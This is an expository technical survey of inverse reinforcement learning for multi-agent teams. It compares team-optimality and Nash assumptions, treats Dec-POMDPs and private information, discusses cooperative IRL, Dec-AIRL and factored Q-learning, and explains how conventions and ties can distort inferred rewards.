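The gap widens with more agents. Four traffic signals with four settings each would give 255 inequalities per joint state under the team assumption and 12 under the equilibrium assumption.

The team condition gives more inequalities than the Nash condition, but that doesn't make it more useful for every purpose. It restricts the players' total reward for every joint action, including those where both players deviate, but leaves each individual reward open. The Nash condition restricts individual rewards, but only at the outcomes a player could reach by changing its own action. If each player has four actions, that covers 4 of the 16 entries in a player's payoff table for a state. The other 12 can take any value. Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate this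 freedom with the stag hunt.

Neither condition implies the other. In the prisoner's-dilemma version of the hunt, the true payoffs satisfy only the team condition when both players hunt stag, and they satisfy only the Nash condition when both hunt hare.

Lin and colleagues also define a *coordination equilibrium*, in which the joint policy gives every player the highest payoff that player could get from any joint action. An observer who assumes one could restrict each player's rewards across the whole payoff table, because the team inequality then holds for $r_1$ and $r_2$ separately. This gives $2(M^2-1)$ inequalities, or 30 when each player has four actions. In the original game, both hunting stag is a coordination equilibrium, since 4 is each hunter's best payoff. Many games have no such outcome, however, and an observer who assumes one also assumes that no player has to give up any payoff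 to cooperate.

### Is cooperation a special case of equilibrium?

Reddy and colleagues write that cooperating agents are "a subcase of the non-cooperative setting" in which the agents maximize a common reward. That relationship alone doesn't justify dropping the team assumption and using the equilibrium method for both cooperating and non-cooperating agents.

For a reward that the agents really do share, the claim is correct in that the true reward satisfies the equilibrium inequalities, but too many other rewards satisfy them as well. Suppose two hunters who pool their catch both hunt hare. The original totals satisfy the Nash condition, because hunting hare together is person-by-person optimal, but they fail the team condition. An observer who treats the team as a subcase loses the inequalities for simultaneous changes, which number $(M-1)^2$ per state, or 9 of the 15 when each agent has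 four actions. Solving for each agent independently also ignores the requirement that the two answers should be the same reward.

The claim fails if the agents have different rewards and maximize their sum. The first of Lin and colleagues' two grid test games is an example. Agents A and B move simultaneously toward separate home cells. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching home, and the game stops as soon as either does. Suppose A is one step from home and B is two steps away. If A goes straight in, A gets 1 and B gets nothing. If A waits one step, for instance by walking into a wall, they can arrive together one step later, for a discounted total of $2\gamma$. A team would therefore have A wait whenever $\gamma$ is above one half. A self-interested A would go straight in, because waiting reduces its own discounted reward from 1 to $\gamma$.

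An observer who applied the Nash condition to a cooperative A would have to reject A's true reward. To explain the delay, the observer would need to assume that A benefits from waiting or from B's arrival. The subcase claim would hold if A's reward were defined as the total, since both agents would have the same reward. But the observer would then be inferring the total twice, once for each agent, and again could not tell what A wants from what B wants.

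### What the grid games tested

Lin and colleagues tested their cooperative method on two grid games. In the second, the agents share one home cell, and two barriers each stop a downward move half the time. For each solution concept, they specified the true rewards, computed a matching joint policy with a learning algorithm, and gave the complete policy to the inverse methods. They compared a method designed for that concept with Reddy and colleagues' Nash method and with single-agent Bayesian IRL, which they applied to agent B while treating agent A as part of the environment.

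The error is the distance between each inferred reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the true reward, so zero is a perfect match. The published errors for the first grid game were as follows.

| Source of the behaviour | Method designed for it | Single-agent IRL | Nash method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | 0.0015 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 0.026 | 0.409 | 0.085 |
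| Correlated equilibrium with the highest total | 0.0013 | 0.287 | 0.089 |
| Nash equilibrium with the highest total | 0 | 0.271 | 0.104 |

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator recommends an action to each player, as a traffic light does, and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation if the others follow theirs. On cooperative behaviour in the second game, the three errors were 0.0002, 0.060 and 0.106.

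The prior explains the low error of 0.0015, since the algebra above rules out recovering two separate rewards from a team's behaviour alone. The first game has 72 states and 16 joint actions, so each agent's reward has 1,152 entries, and the team condition would still hold if reward were moved from one agent to the other at any of them. Lin and colleagues chose priors in which each reward is zero almost everywhere and depends on reaching home, with the other agent's position having little or no effect, all of which is true of the game. The observer therefore began with nearly the right division of reward between the agents, and the behaviour could not have corrected a wrong one. Rescaling both rewards to run from 0 to 1 also hides any error in the scale of A's reward relative to B's.

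The Nash method had an error of 0.104 both when the agents were cooperating, which made its assumption false, and when they were playing a Nash equilibrium, which made it true. On that equilibrium behaviour, the method that Lin and colleagues designed for it had an error of zero. Both methods require the Nash inequalities to hold, but they choose differently among the rewards that pass. Lin and colleagues' version favours rewards that make the observed total high and allows extra terms for what the observer knows about the game. So the difference between 0 and 0.104 in the equilibrium row has nothing to do with the solution concept, and the 0.104 in the cooperative row may not come from assuming self-interest either.

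Lin and colleagues also tested the rewards inferred from the cooperative data by having agents act on them. A new B planned with each method's reward and played alongside the original A, and the researchers measured the mean squared gap between the total value and its maximum. In the first game the gap was 0.099 for the cooperative method, 0.197 for the Nash method and 0.223 for single-agent IRL. The cooperative method's gap was about half the Nash method's, though one might have expected a smaller gap given its reward error of 0.0015. In the second game the cooperative method came close to the maximum, with a gap of 0.00025.

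The researchers didn't report how the cooperative method performs with worse priors, but they varied the prior for a related method in a simplified soccer game, where the players were opponents. An agent using the inferred reward played 5,000 rounds against an agent using the true one. In one setting of the game, the agent using the inferred reward won no rounds and lost 32% with the weakest prior. With the strongest prior and the same observed behaviour, it won about 25% and lost about 25%.

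Lin and colleagues ran each new method only on behaviour from the solution concept it assumes. They never ran the cooperative method on self-interested agents, the comparison that would bear most directly on the team assumption. They list the match between data and assumption among the likely reasons for their good results, along with the strong priors and the absence of noise in the agents' movements.

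Their closest test of a broken assumption is an experiment on incomplete data, using the method for Nash equilibria. They replaced the agents' behaviour with random moves in some of the 72 states of the first grid game. With one state replaced, the error rose from 0 to 0.052. With ten, it was 0.116, higher than the Nash method's error with the complete policy. Self-interested agents would depart from a team's behaviour more systematically, in just those states where one of them could gain at the other's expense, as A could on the doorstep.

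## Teams whose members see different things

Lin and colleagues' players both see the whole grid, and Natarajan and colleagues' controller knows the traffic at every junction. In many teams, though, members see different things. When two people sort fruit together, for example, each knows the condition of the piece in their own hand and has to guess about the other's. Such a team can do as well as its information allows and still look careless to someone who sees everything.

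Suppose the state is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Two agents each choose A or B, and the team receives a reward of 1 if both actions match the state and 0 otherwise. Only agent 1 sees the state. Agent 2 must choose the same action in both states, so the team can succeed in state A or in state B but not in both. The team's highest expected reward is 0.6, which it gets when agent 2 always plays A. A controller who saw the state and chose both actions would get 1.

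In state B this team cannot win, because agent 2 will play A whatever agent 1 does. If agent 1's rule is to play what it sees, it still plays B, and an observer who knows the state records the joint action (B, A), with agent 1's action first.

### Private observations in the model

The standard model for such teams is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) define it in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, the transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a^1,\dots,a^m)$ and the reward $R(s,a^1,\dots,a^m)$ depend on the actions of all $m$ agents, and all the agents share that one reward. After each joint action, every agent $i$ receives its own observation $o^i$. The probability of a set of observations, $O(o^1,\dots,o^m\mid a^1,\dots,a^m,s')$, depends on the joint action and the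 new state. A *local policy* $\delta^i$ gives agent $i$'s action as a function of its own history:

$$a^i_t=\delta^i(o^i_1,\dots,o^i_t).$$

A joint policy consists of one local policy for each agent, which chooses actions using only what that agent has observed. The team wants the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. In a Markov game with a visible state, by contrast, a joint policy could be any rule from states to joint actions.

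A Dec-MDP is a Dec-POMDP in which the agents' combined observations always determine the state, even if no agent could work it out alone. The matching game is a Dec-MDP because agent 1's observation alone determines the state.

Private observations make planning much harder. An algorithm can solve an ordinary MDP in polynomial time. Bernstein and colleagues proved that Dec-POMDPs with a fixed time limit are NEXP-complete (NEXP is nondeterministic exponential time) for two or more agents, and Dec-MDPs for three or more, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for either. Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. Each agent sees one randomly chosen cell of an enormous grid and names a tile for it. The team avoids a penalty only if the two tiles obey the puzzle's rules about which tiles may touch. Neither agent knows the other's cell, so each agent's tile has to fit every cell the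 other might have received. The agents can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if their policies contain a valid tiling of the whole grid.

Many IRL methods solve the planning problem repeatedly, once for each candidate reward. If solving it even once is intractable, the inverse method has to approximate.

### A coordinator who knows only what everyone knows

Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, describe planning in this model as centralized because a planner can choose every agent's strategy before the system runs. Each agent then applies its strategy to its own information.

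*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) turns this planner into an explicit decision maker, the *coordinator*. Each agent's information has a common part, which all the agents have, and a private part. The coordinator sees only the common part. Because the right action may depend on the private part, the coordinator gives each agent a *prescription* instead of an action. A prescription is a function that the agent applies to its private information to get an action.

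In the matching game, the agents share no information except the rules and the probabilities. Agent 1 sees one of two states, so it has four possible prescriptions. Agent 2 sees nothing, so its prescription is just an action. The coordinator compares the eight pairs of prescriptions by expected reward.

| Agent 1's prescription | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Always play A | 0.6 | 0 |
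| Play what you see | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Always play B | 0 | 0.4 |
| Play the opposite | 0 | 0 |

Two pairs tie at 0.6, and choosing between such ties is a separate problem. The table also shows why improving one agent at a time can fail. If both agents always play B, the team earns 0.4, the highest value in that row and column, so the plan is person-by-person optimal but not team-optimal. Nayyar and colleagues describe a common search method that fixes all strategies but one, improves that one, and repeats until nothing changes, so it would stop immediately if it started from this plan.

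When the agents do share an observation, the coordinator can save work by solving separately for each value of that observation. In Nayyar and colleagues' example, each of two agents sees one shared bit and one private bit and chooses one of two actions. Each agent has 16 strategies, so a direct search compares 256 pairs. A coordinator who sees the shared bit compares only 16 pairs of prescriptions for each value of the bit, or 32 in total.

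Over many steps, the coordinator faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the single-agent model in which the decision maker can't see the full state. The hidden state consists of the world's state and every agent's private information. The coordinator observes whatever the agents newly share, and its actions are prescriptions. Nayyar and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to the team's. Any plan for the coordinator corresponds to strategies for the agents with the same expected cost, and vice versa.

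Mahajan and Mannan stress that the coordinator is fictitious. It uses only information that every agent has, so each agent can do the coordinator's calculations itself. A team without a coordinator can therefore act exactly as if it had one, but only under demanding conditions.

Suppose the matching game runs for two rounds with the same state, and agent 2 sees agent 1's first action. Agent 1 plays what it sees in both rounds, while agent 2 plays A in round one and copies agent 1's first action in round two. The team's expected reward is 0.6 in round one and 1 in round two. This plan works only if agent 2 knows agent 1's rule, because an A from an agent that always plays A would reveal nothing. Agent 1 must also want agent 2 to succeed, or it would have no reason to reveal the state truthfully. Finally, neither agent may change the plan privately. If agent 1 privately switches to playing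 the opposite of what it sees in round one, agent 2 copies the wrong action and the team earns nothing in either round.

So the team assumption now requires a shared goal and a plan that everyone knows and no one privately changes, but it no longer requires anyone to see the full state. Theory-of-mind IRL also drops the requirement that everyone know the plan, by modelling what each agent believes about the others.

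### Inferring a reward with the wrong information

An observer of the one-round game sees the team play (A, A) in state A and (B, A) in state B. If the observer assumes a fully informed controller, Lin and colleagues' team condition applies to each state separately, so in state B, (B, A) must be worth at least as much as every other joint action, including (B, B). In fact, (B, A) is worth 0 and (B, B) is worth 1. Watching for longer doesn't correct the error, because this team never plays (B, B).

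An observer who knows that agent 2 can't see the state should compare only joint policies that the team could carry out. Agent 2 could have played B, but it would have had to do so in both states. Write $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the team reward in the two states. Since the team didn't choose that policy,

$$0.6\,R_A(A,A)+0.4\,R_B(B,A)\;\ge\;0.6\,R_A(A,B)+0.4\,R_B(B,B),$$

which rearranges to

$$R_B(B,B)-R_B(B,A)\;\le\;1.5\,\big[R_A(A,A)-R_A(A,B)\big].$$

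Agent 2's switch may gain the team up to 1.5 times as much in state B as it would lose the team in state A. The true gain and loss are both 1, so the true reward satisfies this limit. If we assume an informed controller, the limit on the gain falls to zero, which rules out the true reward.

The informed-controller test is always the stricter of the two, because a joint policy that is the best of all rules from states to joint actions is also the best of the rules the team could carry out. This test excludes the true reward exactly when the team would have done better with full information. In the matching game, the team would have gained an extra 0.4 from full information.

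The error could mislead somebody who used the inferred reward to decide whether to give agent 2 a sensor. The sensor is worth 0.4 a round under the true reward but nothing under the inferred one, because agent 2 would still play A in state B even if it could see the state.

In the two-round game, the observer sees the team play (B, A) and then (B, B) in the same state. A controller who knew the state all along would play both only if they were equally good. An observer who assumes such a controller would therefore conclude that the team is indifferent between the two joint actions, when agent 2 actually switched because it had learned about the state.

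Mahajan and Mannan work out a more realistic case, in which two devices send packets over one channel. Each device can store one packet and can't see whether the other has one. If both transmit at once, both transmissions fail. With a reward of 1 for each success and a penalty of 0.3 for each attempt, the best plan is for both devices to wait one step after a device tries to transmit on a busy channel. Otherwise, the device that is more likely to hold a packet, given the common information, transmits if it has one. Sometimes that device is empty while the other has a packet, so neither transmits. An observer who saw both buffers and the free channel, and assumed an informed controller, would conclude that staying silent was at least as good for the team as sending the packet.

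### When the reward itself is the private information

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines its problem as a Markov game between a human and a robot with identical payoffs. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows, but both see the world's state and each other's actions. The robot is a member of the team instead of an outside observer, and its payoff is the human's reward, so if it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for that person rather than to want coffee itself.

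This game is a Dec-POMDP, so the coordinator construction applies. The construction is unusually simple here because the only private information is $\theta$, which never changes. The coordinator's hidden state is therefore just $(s,\theta)$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$.

The coordinator still has many choices. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a human and a robot preparing a meal, where only the human knows whether it should be a sandwich or tomato soup. One choice is for the human to add bread if the goal is a sandwich and tomatoes if it is soup, while the robot adds bread either way. If the human has $|A^H|$ actions, the robot has $|A^R|$ and there are $|\Theta|$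 possible rewards, the coordinator has $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\,|A^R|$ such choices at each step.

Malik and colleagues cut this to $|A^R|$. Once the planner has fixed the robot's response to each human action, it can calculate the best human action for each $\theta$ directly, because the human has full information. The same change also allows for a human who tends to choose better actions but doesn't always choose the best one, as long as the human takes the robot's response into account.

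In a cooperative plan, ordinary IRL is the robot's best response to a human who acts as though the robot weren't there. But acting that way is often not the human's best response to the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example in which a human values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

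A human who prefers staples and acts alone makes two staples, worth $2(1-\theta)$. Making one of each is worth only 1, so the human loses $1-2\theta$. If this choice leads the robot to make 50 of each instead of 90 staples, the human gains $50-90(1-\theta)=90\theta-40$. The gain exceeds the loss when $\theta>41/92$, or about 0.446. At $\theta=0.49$, for example, the loss is 0.02 and the gain is 4.1. By symmetry, a human who prefers paperclips should also make one of each if $\theta$ is below $51/92$, or about 0.554.

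An observer who assumes that the human is acting alone would infer from one paperclip and one staple that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. The error is small, but it comes from misunderstanding what the human was doing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared reward-maximizing demonstrations with teaching demonstrations on a grid, using 500 random rewards and a robot that ran maximum-entropy IRL. In their illustration, the reward-maximizing demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the teaching demonstration visited both good areas. The robot learned more from the teaching demonstrations on every measure. A program generated both kinds, so the experiment shows what people would gain by teaching this way but not whether they do.

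Designing the robot to serve the human ensures that they share a goal, but not that they both know the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their reduction assumes someone can program both actors to follow a set policy, which is "clearly infeasible in reality" when one is a person.

### One reward, separate actors

Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023) developed *Dec-AIRL* so that a robot could watch two people work and then replace one of them. They model the pair as a Dec-MDP with one common reward. Each agent sees its own local state, and the two local states together make up the global state. Each agent's policy uses only its current local state, not the history that Bernstein and colleagues allow, so the agent can't use anything it learned earlier unless that state includes it.

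The method is adversarial, meaning that it trains two parts against each other. It starts with random policies for the two agents and then repeats these steps:

1. The current policies generate joint trajectories.
2. A *discriminator*, a neural network, trains on a mixture of real and generated examples and learns to tell them apart. Each example is a global state with a joint action.
3. The discriminator's output becomes the common reward, which is high for examples that look real.
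4. Reinforcement learning improves the policies on this reward. A central *critic* estimates the value of the global state during training, but each agent's *actor*, the network that chooses its actions, receives only that agent's local state.

The discriminator estimates the probability that an example is real as $D=e^{f}/(e^{f}+\pi)$, where $f$ is a learned score and $\pi$ is the probability of the joint action under the current policies. The reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f-\log\pi$. The method returns the common reward and both policies, and the robot runs one of the policies without the critic.

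Sengadu Suresh and colleagues first tested this in a simulation where a robot arm feeds a person who leans toward the spoon, using demonstrations from a trained program. They compared Dec-AIRL with MA-AIRL, which models the agents as players in an equilibrium, and Co-GAIL, which models them as a team that sees the global state. To imitate imperfect sensors, they shifted the human's state slightly when they ran the learned policies. The averages over 100 episodes were as follows:

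| Policy | Steps | Unwanted contacts and other conflicts | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 24.5 | 4 | 148.6 |
| Dec-AIRL | 35 | 7 | 143.2 |
| MA-AIRL | 131.2 | 12 | 108 |
| Co-GAIL | 164.5 | 19 | 91.4 |

In the second test, four pairs of people sorted onions on a conveyor, throwing away the blemished ones. Each pair sorted ten batches of ten, and cameras recorded about 25,000 joint state–action pairs. The main danger was a conflict, where both sorters reached for the conveyor at once. Across 2,304 states, the best Dec-AIRL policy produced 27 conflicts, against 96 for MA-AIRL and 153 for Co-GAIL. Sengadu Suresh and colleagues trace many of these conflicts to private information. A person who has inspected an onion knows whether it will go into the bin or back on the conveyor. MA-AIRL and Co-GAIL learned policies that depend on this judgement, which the robot can't see while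 it works.

A physical robot then sorted onions with lab members in five sessions of ten onions each. With either Dec-AIRL or MA-AIRL, 60% of the onions put in the bin were actually blemished, compared with 80% for two people. The Dec-AIRL team found 75% of the blemished onions and the MA-AIRL team found 60%, while two people found all of them. The robot teams' results differed by only one onion in the average session, so this is weaker evidence than the conflict counts.

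These results are good evidence that a robot should learn a policy it can carry out with its own sensors. They are weaker evidence about the inferred reward, because the totals in the feeding test come from scoring the policies on the simulator's reward, not from comparing that reward with the inferred one.

In the matching game, Dec-AIRL could reproduce the team's behaviour perfectly and still rank (B, A) above (B, B), which is the informed-controller observer's mistake. It would correctly hide the state from agent 2's actor, but its discriminator would see both the state and the joint action. The demonstrators never play (B, B) in state B, so when the actors try it during training, the discriminator learns to classify it as not demonstrated and lowers the reward for it.

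### Local rewards under a mixing network

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2024), in *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*, avoid the contest between discriminator and actors, which can make training unstable. They also begin with a Dec-POMDP and a shared reward. Their method learns a function $Q_i(o_i,a_i)$ for each agent, which scores the agent's actions given its current observation. Everything else follows from these scores:

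$$V_i(o_i)=\log\sum_{a_i}e^{Q_i(o_i,a_i)},\qquad \pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)=e^{Q_i(o_i,a_i)-V_i(o_i)}.$$

$V_i$ is the value of an observation, and $\pi_i$ is the agent's policy. The local reward $r_i$ that would justify the scores is an action's score minus the expected discounted value of the agent's next observation.

To train the agents together, two *mixing networks* combine local quantities into team quantities, one from the negatives of the local rewards and the other from the local values. Other networks set the mixing weights from the global state. Training minimizes the sum of the mixed negative reward on the demonstrations and the mixed value at the start, which raises the reward of the demonstrators' actions while keeping values from rising everywhere. After training, each agent acts on its own $Q_i$ without the mixing networks.

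The mixing weights can't be negative, so a rise in one agent's local reward never lowers the team's. Bui and colleagues use this property to prove that the loss is convex in the local scores. They also prove that if the mixing is only a weighted sum, minimizing the team's loss is the same as minimizing a separate loss for each agent. The joint problem then splits into individual ones, as in Natarajan and colleagues' traffic problem.

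More complex mixing clearly helped imitation. In one five-against-five battle task in the strategy game StarCraft II, the method won 63% of its games, compared with 25% for separate learners, 37% for learners combined by a simple sum, and 87% for the demonstrators. However, in a game where one agent can only speak and the other can only move, the method scored −31.3, slightly worse than the −28.6 from directly copying the demonstrators' actions.

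However, the factored form can't always represent the true reward, as the matching game shows. Agent 2 has the same observation in both states and always plays A, so its local reward must be higher for A than for B. The mixing network can change how much this difference counts in each state, but it can't reverse the order. In state B, the learned team reward is therefore never higher for (B, B) than for (B, A), although the true reward is. Bui and colleagues aimed to imitate teams and tested how well the agents play, which this limitation doesn't necessarily affect.

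### Open teams and demonstrations by one person

Dec-AIRL assumes that the same agents work together from start to finish. Sengadu Suresh, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Open Human-Robot Collaboration using Decentralized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop this assumption but keep the common reward and the local policies. Their model adds a label for the current team and, for each joint action, the probability that the team will change. The discriminator also takes this label as input, so the inferred reward can include a penalty for adding a member.

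In a firefighting simulation, an agent faces three fires on a three-by-three grid and can call for help. With up to three agents, the open method earned an average of 37.86 per episode, against 35.73 for ordinary Dec-AIRL. The fires took longer to put out, with the first agent working for 12.36 steps instead of 10.33. But the second and third agents worked for only 9.27 and 8.27 steps, while ordinary Dec-AIRL kept all three present throughout. Part of this advantage comes from the set-up, since a method with fixed membership cannot reduce an agent's working time by calling it later.

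Other recent work keeps the private observations and shared reward but changes how people give demonstrations. Most methods need recordings of a whole team acting well at the same time, and one person can't easily control several robots at once. *R2BC* (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025) has a person control one robot while the others follow their current learned policies. The person switches to the next robot after each episode, and each robot periodically updates its policy by copying the actions the person chose for it, without inferring a reward. In four simulated tasks, this matched or beat copying from coordinated demonstrations of the whole team. A likely reason is that the demonstrator had to respond to the other robots' mistakes, so the robots learned to recover from them.

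In *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026) start from R2BC's policies and improve them by reinforcement learning, using central critics only in training. The resulting teams outperformed the demonstrator on two of four tasks. Zhang and colleagues take the team reward as given, so the demonstrations serve only to make the task easier to learn.

Inferring a reward from such sessions would require a model of how the data arose, because each joint action combines one skilled choice with the choices of half-trained robots. An observer who assumed the group was team-optimal would have to find a reward that made the robots' mistakes worthwhile.

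## Several optimal joint policies for one reward

Two agents each go left or right, and they earn a reward of 1 if they go the same way and 0 if they don't. Both going left is team-optimal, and so is both going right. A single agent with two equally good actions can take either, or alternate at random, without losing any reward. But if each agent in this team tosses its own coin, they match half the time and earn 0.5 on average instead of 1.

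A centralized controller breaks the tie by picking one side and sending both agents there. Separate agents each need a reason to expect the other to choose the same side. When several joint policies are equally good for the team, the one a group has settled on is its *convention*. For example, people drive on the left in Britain and on the right in France. If an observer assumes a centralized controller, their model can't represent a convention, and they may attribute its effects to the reward.

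### How separate agents break a tie

Boutilier's (1996) *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* describes two ways for agents with a shared reward to acquire a convention. A designer can impose one, as with traffic laws, or the agents can learn one by playing. Either method can work one state at a time, so agents that have a convention for one junction may still need one for the next.

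Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, had pairs of agents play the left–right game repeatedly, with a reward of 10 for matching. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. They favoured the action with the higher estimate and experimented less over time. They soon coordinated, on left in about half of the trials and on right in the rest. Since the reward and the learning rule were the same in every trial, the difference was due to chance alone.

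By the end, the agents' estimates were no longer tied. In a pair that had settled on left, an agent that tracked only its own actions valued left at about 10 and right at about 0. Both values are correct as long as the partner goes left. But an observer who recovered both values perfectly, one agent at a time, would conclude that the agent strongly prefers left.

Agents can also lose reward while they are finding a convention. Boutilier (1999), in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, considers agents that choose at random among the optimal actions until their choices match. The planning method adds the state of this process (here, whether the agents have matched yet) to the state of the world, so the agents can work out whether a coordination problem is worth entering.

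Suppose the team can either play the left–right game for a fixed number of rounds or take a sure 0.7 per round. With two rounds, choosing randomly until the first match earns an expected 1.25, less than the sure 1.4. With three rounds, the same strategy earns 2.125, more than the sure 2.1, so the team should play. An observer who assumes a central controller and sees the team decline the two-round game concludes that matching is worth at most 0.7 a round. Matching is actually worth 1, but the team declined because, without a controller, the agents could reach their first match only by chance.

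### A probability of 1 for every optimum

Lin and colleagues assign a likelihood of 1 to any team-optimal joint policy. This assignment relies on their claim that every game has a unique cooperative strategy, but the left–right game is a counterexample. Their definition requires only that no other joint action has a higher total, so left–left and right–right both qualify. The method then gives each a probability of 1, which is impossible because the two outcomes exclude each other and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

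The team inequalities are still correct, but the mistake affects how strongly the behaviour supports one reward over another. If teams choose at random among the optimal joint actions, left–left has a probability of 1 under a reward that makes it the only optimum, 1/2 under the left–right reward, and 1/4 under a reward of zero for everything. Lin and colleagues' likelihood is the same for all three. If a team faces the same choice at ten junctions and goes left every time, the evidence should favour a real preference for left over ten independent ties by 1,024 to 1, but the method still gives both the same likelihood.

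People design many tasks with interchangeable options, which can make joint policies tie exactly. A smooth prior such as a Gaussian gives exact ties probability zero. That could serve as a defense of the uniqueness claim, but it rules out these tasks before the observer has seen anything. The method can also produce ties itself, as it did for the hunters whose inferred totals were both 5.

### A convention that looks like a preference

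Bayesian IRL's model of an imperfect agent, applied to a team as a whole, gives a *softmax* over joint actions: joint action $a$ has a probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(a)}$, with $\beta$ again measuring reliability. If 95% of the recordings are left–left and 5% are right–right, the best-fitting rewards satisfy

$$R(\text{left, left})-R(\text{right, right})=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}=\frac{\ln 19}{\beta}\approx\frac{2.94}{\beta}.$$

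The true difference is zero. The 95% might mean only that 19 teams out of 20 happened to settle on left.

Changing $\beta$ wouldn't solve the problem, because it rescales all the reward differences by the same factor. Suppose that for every 950 cases of left–left and 50 of right–right there are five of each kind of mismatch. The inferred reward for left–left is then higher than for right–right by $\ln 19/\beta$, or about $2.94/\beta$, while the reward for right–right is higher than for a mismatch by only $\ln 10/\beta$, or about $2.30/\beta$. So whatever $\beta$ is, the observer concludes that going left instead of right matters more to the team than matching at all. If every recording is left–left, only the prior limits the inferred preference for left, as with the single agent that always went to room B.

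Dec-AIRL, the adversarial method for teams with private observations, has a similar problem. In this one-step game, the best discriminator sets $e^f$ equal to the demonstrators' probabilities, so the learned score $f$ for left–left is also higher by $\ln 19$.

An observer can instead treat the convention $c$ as a hidden variable:

$$P(a)=\sum_c P(c)\,P(a\mid c,R).$$

This model can explain the recordings either with equal rewards and a 95% share of left-going teams or with a real preference for left, so the observer still needs other evidence to decide between the two.

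How much the error matters depends on how the inferred reward is used. A robot that joins the same population should usually go left anyway, so a false preference for left would help it. But a planner who applied the inferred reward in a town where everyone goes right would give up as much as $2.94/\beta$ in reward per round to move each team to the left, for no benefit. If the reward is already known, the robot would do better to use the behaviour only as evidence about the convention. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, mention earlier work that did this, using a little observed behaviour to steer an agent's training towards an existing group's convention.

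### Opposite conventions in one dataset

Now suppose that 50 teams always go left and 50 always go right. If the observer pools the recordings and fits each agent's policy separately, each agent appears to go left half the time. Two new agents that follow these policies will match only half the time, although the agents in every recorded team always matched. An even split is the worst case. With 95 teams going left and five going right, the new agents would match 90.5% of the time.

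Inferring each agent's reward separately cannot show here whether the agents want to match or avoid each other. Against a partner who goes each way half the time, left and right are equally good for an agent with either goal. A reward of 1 for going opposite ways therefore fits each agent's pooled behaviour as well as the true reward for matching does. An observer who looks at one agent at a time misses that left–right and right–left never occur, which is the evidence that the agents want to match.

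Seo and Unhelkar (2025) write in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* that methods for imitating teams typically assume that all demonstrations come from a single team policy. Their example is a group of people working at two conveyor belts. Teams can divide the work in different ways and do about equally well, but if everyone gathers at one belt, nobody attends to the other.

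### Teams that settle on the worse option

If left–left instead gives a reward of 10, right–right gives 7 and a mismatch still gives nothing, a team that always goes right is person-by-person optimal but not team-optimal, like the hunters who pooled their catch and hunted hare. An observer who assumes team optimality would again reverse the true ranking. An observer who assumes equilibrium can keep the true rewards as a possibility but can't learn the ranking, because neither agent could reach left–left by switching alone.

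Agents with a shared reward can stay on the right if they learn by *fictitious play*, a simple rule that Claus and Boutilier describe. Each agent counts its partner's past actions, treats the frequencies as probabilities, and chooses its best response. Suppose both have gone right for 20 rounds, and agent 1 starts going left to get agent 2 to switch. Agent 2 will follow once 10 times its count of lefts exceeds 7 times its count of rights, which takes 15 rounds. The team forgoes 105 in reward during those rounds. It then gains 3 a round, so it needs another 35 rounds to break even. The reward lost by switching grows with the number of rounds the team has already gone right.

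Claus and Boutilier found a similar problem in a game with three actions per agent. The agents earn 10 if both choose the first action or both choose the third, and 2 if both choose the second. If one chooses the first and the other the third, they receive a penalty. With a penalty of 100, early random exploration makes the first and third actions look much worse than the second, and the agents almost always settle on the second. Some of the agents had learned the value of every joint action, so they correctly ranked the outcomes worth 10 above the one worth 2. An observer who assumed that these agents were team-optimal would wrongly infer that the outcome they settled on had the highest reward.

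Claus and Boutilier tried making the agents more optimistic when the penalty was 10. Agents that assumed their partner would always match them did badly, because there were two ways to earn 10 and they could not agree on one. When the agents weighted this optimism by how likely the partner was to match, they reached 10 every time.

### Inferring hidden roles

An observer who doesn't know which agent does which job can treat the jobs as hidden variables and infer them. *Coordinated Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Le, Yue and colleagues, 2017) does this to learn policies, though not rewards. In its first test, four predators chase one prey on a grid and can catch it only by occupying all four neighbouring cells. Each expert predator always took the same side of the prey, but the learner didn't know which recorded track belonged to which side.

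The method repeats three steps:

1. A hidden Markov model estimates how well each track fits each role, and an assignment algorithm matches the tracks to the roles, one track per role.
2. Each role's policy trains on its tracks while acting alongside the other learned policies, so that it gets used to their mistakes.
3. The new policies generate fresh tracks, and the role model trains on those.

The learned team failed to catch the prey in 8% of games and took 22 steps on average when it succeeded. The experts failed in 2% and took 18.3 steps. When the researchers assigned roles arbitrarily in each game but otherwise kept the training the same, the team failed in 70% of games and took 42 steps, even though the researchers had made the prey easier to catch.

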